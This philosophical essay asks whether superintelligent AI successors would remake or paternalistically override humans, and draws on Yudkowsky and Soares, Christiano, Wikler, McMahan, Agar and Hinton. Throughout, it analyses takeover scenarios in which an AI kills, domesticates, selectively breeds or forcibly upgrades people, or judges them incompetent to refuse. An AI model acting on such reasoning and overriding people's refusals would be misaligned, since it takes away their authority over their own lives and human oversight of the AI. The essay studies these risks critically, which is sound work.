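This defence doesn't cover human children, who also suffer and never agreed to it. To a species without pain, a parent who lets a child suffer illness and heartbreak because it builds character may look like a milder Babyeater. The humans can answer that the harm is far smaller, and that most people who had such childhoods are glad to be alive. Those are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't explain why a child should have to suffer at all once somebody can prevent it.

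A less drastic arrangement would free children from pain and let them choose at eighteen whether to acquire it. This would stop the suffering of people who cannot consent and leave adults as they are. Human parents might hate it, because their children would grow up unable to share a large part of their parents' lives. But if the Superhappies care only about suffering that nobody has agreed to, their argument justifies nothing beyond this arrangement.

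Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Superhappies carry out their plan. In the other, the crew blow up an inhabited star system to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people so that the survivors can remain as they are. The Superhappies never wanted to hurt anyone, and they offer to change themselves too, which most conquerors don't do. But they also want to live in a universe without pain, and changing the humans would give them that whether or not it was good for the humans.

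## The case that successors would remake humans for their own purposes

A successor could want to change people for its own purposes, unlike the Superhappies, who believe their changes would be good for people. It might want some humans around, find the present ones unsatisfactory, and produce a version that suits it better. Some people expect successors to accept a refusal, and others expect them to override it for the refuser's own good. Both groups tend to assume that successors care about that person's welfare. If successors don't, humans could survive but lose whatever made survival worthwhile.

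### The valuable part and the old grudge

In his 1998 discussion of superintelligences that value humans but want to save resources, Yudkowsky added that perhaps only the "valuable" part of us would remain. He didn't say which part, but shortly before he had named the experience of pleasure as the most plausible candidate for something with real value. If a superintelligence valued only that, it might keep a person's capacity for pleasure and discard their memories, opinions and friendships to save resources. Most people would say it had killed that person, even if it could truthfully claim to value humans.

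The same essay gives a reason to expect superintelligences to replace humans rather than edit them. Programmers patch old code because they lack the time and patience to rewrite it. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences, which don't get bored, would have no reason to alter things instead of reconstructing them. On this view, a superintelligence that disliked human bad temper would work out what it wanted from humans and build that, rather than remove the bad temper from each person. The original humans would survive only if it wanted them.

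Michael Lorrey (1997), in *Uploading, that's needed !!*, suggested a cruder motive to the Extropians list. Sandberg had told the list that not every posthuman would be a saint, and worried about accidents, such as cleaning machines that clean away the biosphere. Lorrey expected deliberate harm. He thought the first posthumans would come from the most intelligent people, many of whom had suffered for it at school, and that at least one would hate ordinary people and despise opponents of technology. That posthuman might eliminate these people, or forcibly turn them into the kind of person they used to look down on, which Lorrey said would achieve the same thing "without killing anyone".

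Lorrey's only evidence was a comparison with how some conservative Muslim countries had reacted to Western technology and ideas, which shows how people may resist change but not that those who bring it are vengeful. Most people who were bullied at school don't spend their adult lives planning revenge. Still, the prediction could come true if just one posthuman had a long enough lead over everyone else and a grudge that survived enhancement. Vinge had hoped that successors would be kinder because they remembered being human, but Lorrey thought some would remember how other humans had treated them and hold it against them.

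His converts would presumably become cleverer, so they might even benefit. A bystander would find it hard to distinguish their conversion from the upgrade Corbin hoped for.

### Wolves and dogs

The modern argument is that successors could want to remake humans without holding a grudge against them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask whether a superintelligence might keep humans as pets. They point out that people keep dogs and not wolves. Wolves are unpleasant to own, so people slowly bred a kind they liked better. If biotechnology could supply a synthetic dog that was just as cuddly but never threw up on the couch or died, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary dogs would still be popular a century later. Likewise, even an AI that wanted vaguely human-shaped creatures around could probably make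 some it liked better than us.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, treats human survival as a niche scenario and calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the same supplement, gives two central reasons: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. The comparison with dogs is meant to show readers who doubt the second reason that some interest in humans wouldn't be enough.

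The argument needs five premises, and most of them are empirical claims about minds that nobody has built.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The successor has some preference about humans | Empirical | Successors turn out to be wholly indifferent |
| The preference is about what humans are like, more than about existing people getting what they want | Empirical | Successors give weight to the wishes of weaker beings |
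| Of all the beings it could make, present humans are very unlikely to be its favourite | Mostly conceptual, if the premise above is true | It wants the originals because they are the originals |
| It can make its favourite version cheaply | Empirical | Some limit on technology that intelligence can't overcome |
| Nothing else stops it | Empirical | A rival, a law or a rule that its designers built in |

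The claim that present humans are unlikely to be a successor's favourite version of humans rests on counting. Suppose a successor cares about ten human traits, each with ten possible settings. Present humans have only one of the ten billion combinations. If the successor's preferences have nothing to do with how humans are, the chance that humans match them on every trait is one in ten billion. But the preferences of a successor trained on human writing may well be related to how humans are. The argument also fails if a successor values humans as a collector values antique chairs. The collector wants an original and not a more comfortable copy, however good it is, so a successor with the same attitude would have no use for improved humans.

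The history of dogs doesn't fully support the argument. Breeders changed later generations and left each living animal as it was. People also didn't have to get rid of wolves to have dogs. They killed a great many wolves, but largely because wolves ate their livestock, and today people who would never keep a wolf give money to protect wild ones. A successor that wanted nicer creatures could likewise make them elsewhere and leave existing humans alone, if it gave up little enough by sparing Earth. It would have a reason to alter those humans only if it minded what they were like.

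*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement, imagines an AI that preserves a version of humanity it has "edited to be more palatable to it", and compares this to conservation-minded people who might edit child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites out of nature. Another page, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, calls the wish to preserve nature a "weird contingent drive" that AIs probably won't share, which is a reason to doubt that an AI would conserve us as we conserve wild animals. Even people who have this wish don't want to preserve everything exactly as it is, as the mosquito example shows.

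Mosquitoes are a special case, though. People would edit them because mosquitoes kill children, but have no wish to edit herons. The comparison suggests that a successor would change humans to the extent that it objected to something they do or undergo. It might object to a lot, since humans suffer, fight, eat other animals and could build a second superintelligence. A successor that was fond of people but worried about rivals might remove their interest in computer science.

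*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same argument about usefulness as about pets. People stopped keeping horses for transport once they had cars, and still keep chickens only because nobody can yet make meat more cheaply. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* argues similarly that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options than humans. These replies apply to a successor that wants humans for something they provide, but not to one that cares what happens to the humans themselves.

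### What slight care would attach to

Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed over whether an AI might care in that way. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI with no concern for humans would destroy them. He also considered the hope that it might care a tiny bit, enough to leave humans alone. He thought that making an AI care even that much, and keep caring as it grew more capable, was almost as hard as the entire problem of aligning it with human interests.

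Christiano replied that this was the crux and that Soares had hardly discussed it. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth in extra resources, so even a very weak preference about them would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including "treating fictional characters well" and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw many ways for an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. But he also thought a takeover had about an even chance of involving billions of deaths, and that conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die.

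Soares partly agreed. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count building an optimised facsimile of humanity as sparing us. He thought that people who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes, and that an AI preserving humanity in the same spirit would turn it into something else.

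They disagree specifically about what slight care would attach to. In another argument with Soares, Christiano said that if people cared only about how cows look, cow-shaped objects could satisfy them better than cows do. He thinks people also care, a little, about the actual cows getting what they want. If a weaker species could talk and clearly hated the help on offer, he expects most people would try something else.

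Soares doubted that humans are like this. He guessed that if we met young aliens, we would teach them the meaning of friendship rather than fulfil their desires or leave them alone to mature. He also worried that aliens might accept each step of the help and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano argued in the exchange that a misaligned AI might show humans mercy. This moved Soares somewhat, though he was unsure how far, toward thinking that such an AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

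A small calculation shows why Christiano's point about cost can't settle this. Suppose people don't want to be changed. Let *c* be the value to a successor of the resources it takes to keep them, *w* the value it puts on existing people getting what they want, and *v* the value it puts on humans being exactly as it would like. Let *s*, between 0 and 1, measure how close present humans already come to that ideal. Leaving people as they are is then worth *w* + *sv*, and remaking them is worth *v*. If both take the same resources, the successor leaves them as they are only if

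*w* > (1 − *s*)*v*.

What the successor gives up by keeping humans, *c*, determines whether it keeps any, but not which kind. If *c* is one trillionth of everything the successor cares about, and the weight it gives to people's wishes, *w*, is ten trillionths, then its respect for those wishes is ten times stronger than it needs to be to save their lives. But suppose the value it places on humans matching its ideal, *v*, is a thousand trillionths, and humans are already 90% of the way there. Remaking them then gains it a hundred trillionths and loses it only ten, so it spares everybody and then changes them. If *v* were fifty trillionths, remaking them would gain only five, and it would leave them alone. Christiano gives good reasons to think that *w* could exceed *c*, but neither he nor Soares has a way to measure *w* against *v*.

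In the sum, people's wishes are one more thing to trade. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. An AI like that wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would try to respect the boundaries of those already here, and would do the same for octopus people. If it treated a boundary as a limit on what it may do, a larger *v* would make no difference. The commenter added that humanity might get only some virtual world in a tiny corner of existence. Moving people there without asking would cross most of their boundaries, so this protection depends on what the AI thinks a boundary is.

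The 2025 supplement answers the hope for slight care by granting it. It supposes that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want", as one among millions or billions, and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. The AI's other preferences would distort this one, so it would probably still want to edit the people. There would also be many ways to carry it out:

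- The AI grants every wish within a small budget, and humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It satisfies people's spite as faithfully as their love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for good, however much they chafe.
- It lets people grow and change, but tilts the process toward its own tastes.
- It counts nearly all life forms equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes.

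Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and conclude that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target.

These arguments are persuasive about an AI that tries to give people what they want, because it would need a theory of what they want. An AI that only left people alone would need much less. If it provided nothing and never altered anyone without permission, it would avoid the disasters that come from granting wishes. People might find it disappointing, but they would still be themselves. It would need some idea of what counts as altering someone, since an argument, a medicine and a change in the weather all affect people, but it could make many mistakes about that without turning them into something else.

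Humans are our only example of a mind that cares slightly about weaker beings, and their record supports both men. India keeps outsiders away from North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have made it clear that they don't want visitors. Canada took Indigenous children from their parents and put them in residential schools to make them into a different kind of person, and some of the staff sincerely believed they were helping. Humans did both within a century, so it is hard to be confident about how a different kind of mind would act.

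### Whose standard

Those schools called what they did education. A parent and a breeder could likewise perform the same upgrade and describe it in the same kind words, differing only in the standard by which they judge it an improvement. One way to tell which standard a successor is using is to ask what it would do if the person's good conflicted with its own preference. A mother who has her son vaccinated would stop if she learned that the vaccine would harm him. People go on breeding flat-faced bulldogs although many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Most bulldog owners adore their dogs, so we can't tell from affection whose standard is in use.

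By this test, the upgrade Corbin wanted is parental, because he would have no reason to want it if it didn't make people better off. Lorrey's vengeful posthuman would go ahead whether or not people benefited. The Superhappies are harder to classify, because in the story they never have to choose between the humans' good and their own.

Parents don't always pass the test either. Some push a child into the family business because they want an heir, and even a parent who aims at the child's good relies on their own opinion of what that is. A benevolent successor that upgrades someone by force takes away that person's final say over their life, but it is at least trying to judge correctly what is good for them. A successor that remakes people for its own purposes can't misjudge what is good for them, because it isn't trying to find out.

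In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count themselves among the people who long for humanity to grow up, "transforming itself in the process". But they object to an AI steering that growth toward something that isn't wonderful "by our lights". The word "our" is worrying for someone who wants no transformation at all, because humanity's standard could be as foreign to that person as the AI's.

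The person would have trouble telling the two kinds of successor apart beforehand, since both would say that the change is for the best. One clue is whether the upgrade includes abilities that help the person but inconvenience the successor, such as a better ability to see through it or leave it. Breeders tend to select against traits that inconvenience them. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, points out that they ruthlessly select dogs against aggression toward people. But a successor with a big enough lead could grant such abilities without being inconvenienced, and one that cared about people might withhold some as dangerous. Good behaviour doesn't prove much either. According to the supplement, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice.

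After an upgrade, it may be even harder for a person to tell whether the successor acted as a parent or a breeder, because the upgrade can change the person's tastes. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post about humans whom an AI selectively breeds, suggests that they might feel only a fraction of the suffering we do, and notes that dogs are generally happier than wolves in captivity. The person's contentment wouldn't settle the question, since a parent or a breeder might want them to be content. To judge, they would need to remember what they used to value, still see its appeal, and have some way to go back. A parent has reason to preserve all of that in case the upgrade was a mistake. A breeder doesn't have that reason, but might still preserve it if it preferred humans who felt nostalgic.

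The change might also happen without anyone refusing anything. In his Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Matt Jones (2026) described how wolves became dogs over many generations, without force, by lingering near the campfire for warmth and scraps. He asked where the campfires of AI are and who is choosing to sit beside them. The Human Progress article defines domestication as control over reproduction. By that definition, an AI could domesticate humanity without altering any living adult, just by influencing who has children and with whom. Each generation would find its own tastes natural and its parents' a little odd, as generations usually do. Only someone who still held the original standard could see how far the change had gone, and by then everyone else might think that person needed an upgrade.

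## Whether a large gap in ability puts adults in the position of children

A successor that overruled someone's refusal would probably claim that the person was not competent to refuse. Courts already judge some adults incompetent, and parents assume that young children are. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that a society of cognitively enhanced people could be right to judge everyone else incompetent.

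### Wikler's argument

Wikler's chapter appeared in a collection on human enhancement. *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction that Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom wrote for the book, summarises it, and Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quoted long extracts on his blog. Wikler began with people who have mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. On certain farms, he wrote, they do not seem dull to themselves, but they do as soon as they move to a city. His argument runs roughly as follows:

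1. People differ in cognitive ability. Equality among citizens means that all competent adults have the same civic status, however clever they are.
2. Whether somebody can manage their own life depends partly on their surroundings.
3. The majority arranges those surroundings to suit itself, and this makes some less able people incompetent.
4. The majority may then limit these people's liberty to protect them from serious harm, while leaving them as much free choice as it can. Nobody has a natural right that rules out every arrangement in which they do badly.
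5. If most people were enhanced, they would arrange society to suit themselves, and today's normal adults would be unable to manage in it.
6. Enhanced people could therefore limit the liberty of today's normal adults for their own good.

Wikler asked whether enhanced people would be within their rights to do this and answered, "In a word: yes." *Human Enhancement Ethics* describes his answer as tentative and limited to certain circumstances, but adds that enhanced people might even have a duty to treat the rest paternalistically. A duty would be worse than a right for someone who wants to be left alone, because enhanced people could choose not to exercise a right. The restrictions could be severe, since mentally incompetent adults today may lose the vote, control of their money and the freedom to go where they like.

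An invented scale shows how an adult could end up in the position of a child without changing. Suppose ordinary life, which includes signing leases, following prescriptions and avoiding swindlers, requires an ability of 70. A woman with an ability of 100 has more than she needs, but a man with 60 has too little, so a guardian looks after his money. Enhanced people then become the majority and redesign contracts, transport and medicine for themselves, which raises the requirement to 140. The woman still has an ability of 100, but that is now only 71% of what she needs, while the man had 86% when he got his guardian. If his shortfall justified a guardian, hers seems to as well.

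But a guardian is only one way to deal with the missing 40 points. The enhanced could also keep some districts where life demands only 70, as on Wikler's farms, give her an assistant that makes up the difference, or raise her own ability to 140. Only the last is an upgrade, and Wikler's argument concerns what people may do, so it doesn't show that others may alter their minds. A successor that wanted to use it to justify upgrading her would need another premise, perhaps that one upgrade restricts her less than a lifetime of supervision.

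The fourth step is also open to doubt. Wikler may be right that less able people can't veto every arrangement that puts them at a disadvantage, since almost any arrangement does that to somebody. But this doesn't entitle the majority to choose any arrangement it likes and then take charge of the people who can't manage under it. Suppose a town tears up its pavements to make room for faster cars, and then forbids people without cars to leave home, for their own safety. The ban might really save lives once the pavements are gone, but the pedestrians could fairly reply that the town should put the pavements back. Unmodified humans could likewise ask a successor to keep a place where they can manage, if it would give up very little by doing so.

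### Competence as a margin and as a threshold

In the example, the woman becomes incompetent because the demands on her rise, not because of the gap between her and the enhanced majority. Even if a superintelligence were a million times cleverer than she is, she would cope as well as before if it left her streets, shops and contracts as they were.

*Human Enhancement Ethics* asks us to imagine people as far above a normal adult as a normal adult is above somebody we now call incompetent. This suggests that competence depends on how one compares with the cleverest minds around. But when a genius moves to a village, the other villagers can still run their own lives, so that view is hard to believe.

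Wikler also considered a threshold view, on which anyone above a fixed level of ability has full civic status. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, adopted Tom Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold makes any difference, whereas a very large improvement above a weak one might, though a moderate one does not. The table applies each view to the woman whose ability is 100.

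| What competence depends on | Demands rise from 70 to 140 | A far cleverer mind arrives, but demands stay at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with the demands of life | She loses it | She keeps it |
| Ability compared with the cleverest minds around | She loses it if they are far enough above her | She loses it |
| A strong threshold at 70 | She keeps it | She keeps it |
| A weak threshold at 70, with another far above | She keeps it, unless self-government belongs to the higher level | Same as for rising demands |

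The philosopher Allen Buchanan is the best-known defender of a threshold. He was writing about moral status rather than competence, but the argument for a threshold of competence has the same structure. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, quotes him as saying that "what matters is whether one has the capacity in question." On his view, once a being can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for itself, doing these things better doesn't raise its status. Buchanan could point out that people already differ widely in how well they reason, and hardly anyone thinks better reasoners should count for more.

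A very large gap tests this defence, because all the evidence for it comes from humans. Agar points out that the equality we observe among humans fits a weak threshold just as well as a strong one, if we all fall within the range where differences don't matter. He compares a weak threshold to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but there can still be an advanced class above them.

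The language school example helps Agar show that a higher level is possible, but it is also some comfort to unmodified humans. If the school opens an advanced class, the intermediate Spanish students can still do whatever they could do before, such as order dinner in Madrid. So even if posthumans stood above a second threshold, a human would keep authority over her own life unless it had always depended on nobody standing above her, and nobody who defends that authority seems to have thought it did. People usually say that an adult may run her own life because she can understand it and has to live it.

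### The classical-liberal reply

In *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), Gentzel answers Wikler with the Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive "Normals". Under classical liberalism, competent people may restrict the liberty of incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to cognitively normal people, because they are already competent.

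John Stuart Mill drew the most famous version of this line. *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* recounts that he meant his principle of liberty for "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". He thought that until people can listen to reason, others may sometimes rule them for their own good. After that, others may use force to stop them from harming someone else, but not to stop them from harming themselves.

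How well this holds when the gap in ability is large depends on what maturity means. If it means that a person can follow reasons, form plans and change her mind when she hears a good argument, then the arrival of cleverer beings doesn't make her any less mature. If it means that she can manage in the world around her, her maturity depends on the demands of that world, and Wikler's argument applies again. Gentzel therefore needs the first definition, which depends only on a person's own mental abilities.

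Even that version has a problem, because a successor may have reasons that no human can follow. It could argue that, for those reasons, humans are like small children who can't be reasoned with yet. But humans can follow many other reasons, including most of those that bear on how they want to live. And if a successor can't explain to a competent adult why she should change, this may only show that she doesn't share its reasons.

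Mill's own use of the principle is more worrying. He excluded what he called "backward" societies from it, and he spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The principle was supposed to protect every mature adult, but Mill took his own society as the standard of maturity and so excluded some hundreds of millions of them. Enhanced people could likewise sincerely accept everything Gentzel says about competence and still classify unmodified humanity as backward. A consistent liberal can answer that Mill misapplied the principle and should have looked at individuals. But successors would be the ones applying it, and they would have more reason than Mill did to think themselves advanced.

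Wikler's opponents can also draw on Bromwich and Millum, who argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that competence consists of two distinct rights: the power to alter claims, as when a patient's consent allows a surgeon to cut her open, and a claim against paternalism. If a person can have one without the other, an enhanced society might reasonably refuse to enforce contracts that an unmodified human signs with a posthuman bank, since she can't understand them. That would protect her from fraud without entitling anyone to decide where she lives, let alone what kind of mind she has.

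However clever the successor is, a threshold of competence can also fail if it rises with the value of what is being refused. Doctors often want better evidence of competence when a patient refuses something important. A doctor is unlikely to question a man's competence for turning down a cream for a rash, but might if he turned down an easy cure for a fatal infection. A successor can offer a larger benefit than any doctor could, perhaps a million more years of life. If the standard keeps rising with the value of the offer, eventually no human will be able to meet it, and nobody will be allowed to refuse the most generous offers. To avoid this, defenders of a threshold need to cap it at a level of understanding that is enough for any decision about one's own life, whatever the stakes.

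### Hanson's challenge to paternalists

Hanson used Wikler's argument as a test. He asked whether people who think their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives would accept having their own lives ruled by future people with greatly enhanced minds. One reader answered no, without giving a reason.

A paternalist can pass the test by answering yes. Wikler came close to this when he asked whether we object to guardianship only because we would be the ones under it. Someone who accepts guardianship for others and would accept it for himself if he were equally far out of his depth is at least consistent. He may also be right. People who fear losing their judgement in old age often choose someone to make decisions for them when they do.

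The paternalist could also answer no, on the grounds that he restricts other people because they fall below a fixed threshold, and the arrival of someone cleverer wouldn't put him below it. This is a respectable answer, but it means he can't appeal to his own superiority. He can no longer defend a rule about what other competent adults may eat, smoke or gamble by saying that experts know better. The challenge is therefore a much more serious problem for people who want experts to run the lives of ordinary adults than for people who only want to look after those who can't understand their situation.

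According to *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Hanson's own chapter in the same book warned against "moral arrogance" toward our distant descendants, because people are often overconfident about morality and deceive themselves about how good their reasons are. He argued that we should be especially wary of regulating our descendants, who will know everything we could tell them and a great deal more. This argument may not protect us, because most of it no longer applies when successors consider regulating us. They will have heard our side, they may know far more than we do, and they may be less prone to self-deception. Hanson also gave moral weight to autonomy, and that part of his view would protect unmodified humans.

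### What capacity law asks

English law only partly fits Wikler's premise. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an adult must be assumed to have the capacity to decide unless someone shows otherwise. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks it. Before anyone concludes that she can't make a decision, they must take all practicable steps to help her make it. For that particular decision, she must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. If she can't do all of this, she lacks capacity only when the cause is an impairment or disturbance in the working of her mind or brain.

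The woman in the example has no such impairment. She is like a tourist in Tokyo who can't read the signs. The tourist may get badly lost and might come to harm, but no court would appoint a guardian for her. She needs a map or an interpreter. If legislators left the Act unchanged, unmodified humans could find the enhanced world bewildering and still keep the right to make their own decisions.

Enhanced judges could get around this without amending the Act. An impairment is a departure from how a mind ought to work, and judges who had never met an unmodified human might use their own minds as the standard. By that standard, someone who forgets most of what they hear within a week would seem to have a disorder.

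International law goes further than the Act. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. The committee that monitors the convention interprets this to mean that states should replace guardians who decide for people with arrangements that help people decide for themselves. Many countries haven't done so. England still allows others to decide in the best interests of someone who lacks capacity, so Wikler's premise still holds for some people there. But he treated restriction as the normal response to a person who can't cope, and the law has been moving away from that.

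Lawmakers have also moved away from treating competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without taking away protection they need. A man who can't manage an inheritance may be able to decide whom to marry. By the same reasoning, a human who can't follow posthuman finance may still be able to decide whether she wants a posthuman mind. That decision is harder than whom to marry, since she knows nobody who has become posthuman and then changed back. But she knows well what she values about her present life, which is the part of the decision that matters most to someone who refuses.

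A large gap in ability could work in people's favour by making better support possible. A human social worker can patiently explain a tenancy agreement using pictures. A superintelligence could presumably explain far more, to far more people, in a way that suits each of them. So the wider the gap, the less often it should need to decide for anyone. In the example, it could make up the missing 40 points by helping the woman, without altering her mind.

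Help of this quality also influences the person receiving it. A helper that understands someone completely will almost certainly know which answer each explanation of a choice will produce. If it prefers one of the answers, she might never be able to tell whether she decided or it did. The helper could reduce the problem by letting her consult a rival helper that wants the opposite answer, or by treating her first unaided refusal as final. Both measures would be awkward, but they don't require anyone to declare her incompetent.

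Unmodified humans might still lose their place in politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, a 2015 paper by Douglas, points out that adults are usually thought to have the right to build political institutions too complicated for children and some cognitively disabled adults to take part in effectively. "Superenhanced" beings who could cooperate in much more sophisticated ways might likewise have the right to replace our institutions with theirs, even if we could no longer take part. Humans would then have no effective vote, but that alone wouldn't give anyone control over their private lives. Similarly, a resident foreigner can't vote for the government of the country where she lives, but its doctors still need her consent before they operate.

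### Whether enhanced beings could count for more

Losing authority over one's life is different from having lower moral status. Children have little authority but full moral status. Nobody tells a wild wolf how to live, yet most people would kill it to save a child. Wikler's argument is only about the loss of authority. Other philosophers have asked whether enhanced beings could also have a higher moral status than unmodified humans. If they did, the comparison with children would overstate our position, because children have the same moral status as adults.

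McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagined "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. McMahan observed that few people hold absolutely to the common claim that persons are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for somebody else's benefit. Most would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could save a large enough number, so they actually believe that persons have a very low degree of violability. Beings such as supra-persons could therefore have an even lower degree.

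To illustrate this, he supposed that we may kill one innocent person only to save about a thousand others from murder. If supra-persons had a higher status, it might be permissible to kill one of us to save only 950 or 900 of them, while killing one of them might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 of us. On these figures, a supra-person counts for between 1.05 and two ordinary people. That difference is much smaller than the one most people see between themselves and a chimpanzee, and humans would notice it only in a catastrophe.

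McMahan suspected that Buchanan's threshold objection was right about improvements to capacities we already have. But he thought that enhancing several capacities together might produce a new one, as self-consciousness seems to have emerged from capacities that our animal ancestors already had. For example, supra-persons might directly experience another being's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be a better basis for moral conduct than empathy. Or they might have the robust kind of free will that people have often believed sets humans above animals, if such free will is a coherent idea and we lack it.

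McMahan conceded that these speculations prove nothing. His suspicion of the usual view is more persuasive. That view holds that there is only one important line, with all humans past the fetal stage and any posthumans above it, and all animals below it. McMahan called this "too congenial to be true". But a convenient belief can be true, and supra-persons would also find it congenial to conclude that there are two lines, with themselves above both.

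Agar thought that a higher status was probable. Buchanan had asked why, if there is such a status, nobody can describe what a being would need to qualify for it. Agar answered that if the qualification is a way of thinking, anyone who properly understood it could think that way, at least haltingly, and would already qualify. Similarly, a person who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the key steps of the proof. We should therefore expect to be unable to describe the standard for "post-persons", as he called them.

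Agar then argued by induction. We already recognise three levels of status: rocks, which have none; sentient animals that are not persons; and persons. All three fall within a fairly small range of mental ability, while the range above us has no limit. He thought there was probably at least one more level above us. He compared this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where people reason from only one inhabited planet, whereas he had three levels to reason from.

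Three levels are still not many to generalize from, and each step up has an explanation. Animals rank above rocks because they can suffer, and people rank above other animals because they can give reasons and answer for their actions. These explanations don't suggest a fourth level. Agar would say that we couldn't understand the explanation for a fourth if we heard it, and he may be right. But if his argument implies that we won't find that explanation, our failure to find it can't count as evidence for the argument. He doesn't claim that it does, so his case rests entirely on the induction from the first three levels.

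To settle the matter, Agar suggested that we defer to cognitively superior beings if they are sincere. He defers to better mathematicians in the same way, believing that 0.99 recurring equals 1 even though it still seems absurd to him. However, the mathematicians gain nothing if he agrees, whereas post-persons who concluded that they counted for more than we do would be judging their own case. Slaveholders also judged their own case, though they were often sincere and some were very intelligent.

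Agar worried most about what would happen if post-persons treated us exactly as we deserved. Chances to gain something by a sacrifice are far more common than catastrophes that require one. We do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and we would not give a monkey priority over a human patient for the resulting treatment. Post-persons might find humans equally useful for research, since the two would be closely related.

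Agar's argument depends on why we may not sacrifice a person for someone else's benefit today. The reason could be that persons can reason about how to act, which would remain true whoever else existed. It could also be that nobody now has a higher status than persons, which would stop being true when post-persons arrived. Agar thinks the evidence favours the second explanation. We feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for human benefit, so a higher status seems to permit using those with a lower one.

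But these examples don't favour it, because carrots and monkeys lack the kind of reasoning that persons have, and we would expect people to use them in these ways on either explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case in which beings who can reason and answer for themselves meet beings of a higher status, and we have never seen one. Until we do, Agar has described his fear well but hasn't shown that it is likely to come true. He says he isn't certain of it, but he thinks that even a moderate probability makes it wrong to create post-persons. That recommendation is for designers and no longer helps once successors exist.

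If humans did count for less, successors might have a new reason to offer them upgrades. Agar notes that a sheep with the mental powers of a human would gain a person's protections. A human could likewise gain a post-person's protections by becoming a post-person. Nobody would have to force her, but she might not feel free to refuse if refusing meant she could still be used in experiments.

### Hinton's maternal AI

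In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He doubted that humans could keep control of much more intelligent machines by dominating them. He argued that the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and that this works because she cares about the baby. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with this framing and called instead for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

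A mother is a good model for Hinton's proposal, which deals with the danger that successors might not care whether we live. But while a baby can wake its mother by crying, it can't decide what it eats, where it lives or whether it is vaccinated. Adults in the baby's position would be cared for but have no authority over their own lives, which is why Li's objection matters. If the choice were between a caring successor and an indifferent one, most people would still do well to choose the caring one Hinton proposes.

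The maternal model is also incomplete, because a good mother wants her child to grow up, and an adult human has no set later stage to grow into. A maternal successor might decide that a woman of forty won't be grown up until she is posthuman, and upgrade her. Or it might accept that she will never be posthuman and treat her as a baby for the rest of her life, but she would have reason to object to either treatment.

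For people who want to remain as they are, Hinton's proposal would need to copy a mother's relationship with her grown-up children. The mother of a forty-year-old may be wiser than he is and may think he neglects his teeth. She tells him so, but a good mother doesn't force him to see a dentist. She has learned to go on caring after her authority ended, which happened when he reached ordinary human adulthood and didn't require him to become as wise as she is. Designers who want a maternal AI would have to build in this restraint as well as the care, and an instinct modelled on mothers and babies might not include it.

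It is also unclear whether the upgrade would be for the human's own sake, as a mother's wish for her baby to grow up is supposed to be. McMahan argues that the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends partly on their psychological connection to the person who will enjoy it. That connection is weak when a being with very low capacities acquires high ones, so he concludes that there is little reason to enhance an animal for its own sake. The same may be true of upgrading a human if posthumans are as far above us as he imagines. *Weak transhumanism* reports Agar's related worry that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, and would in effect have killed their past selves.

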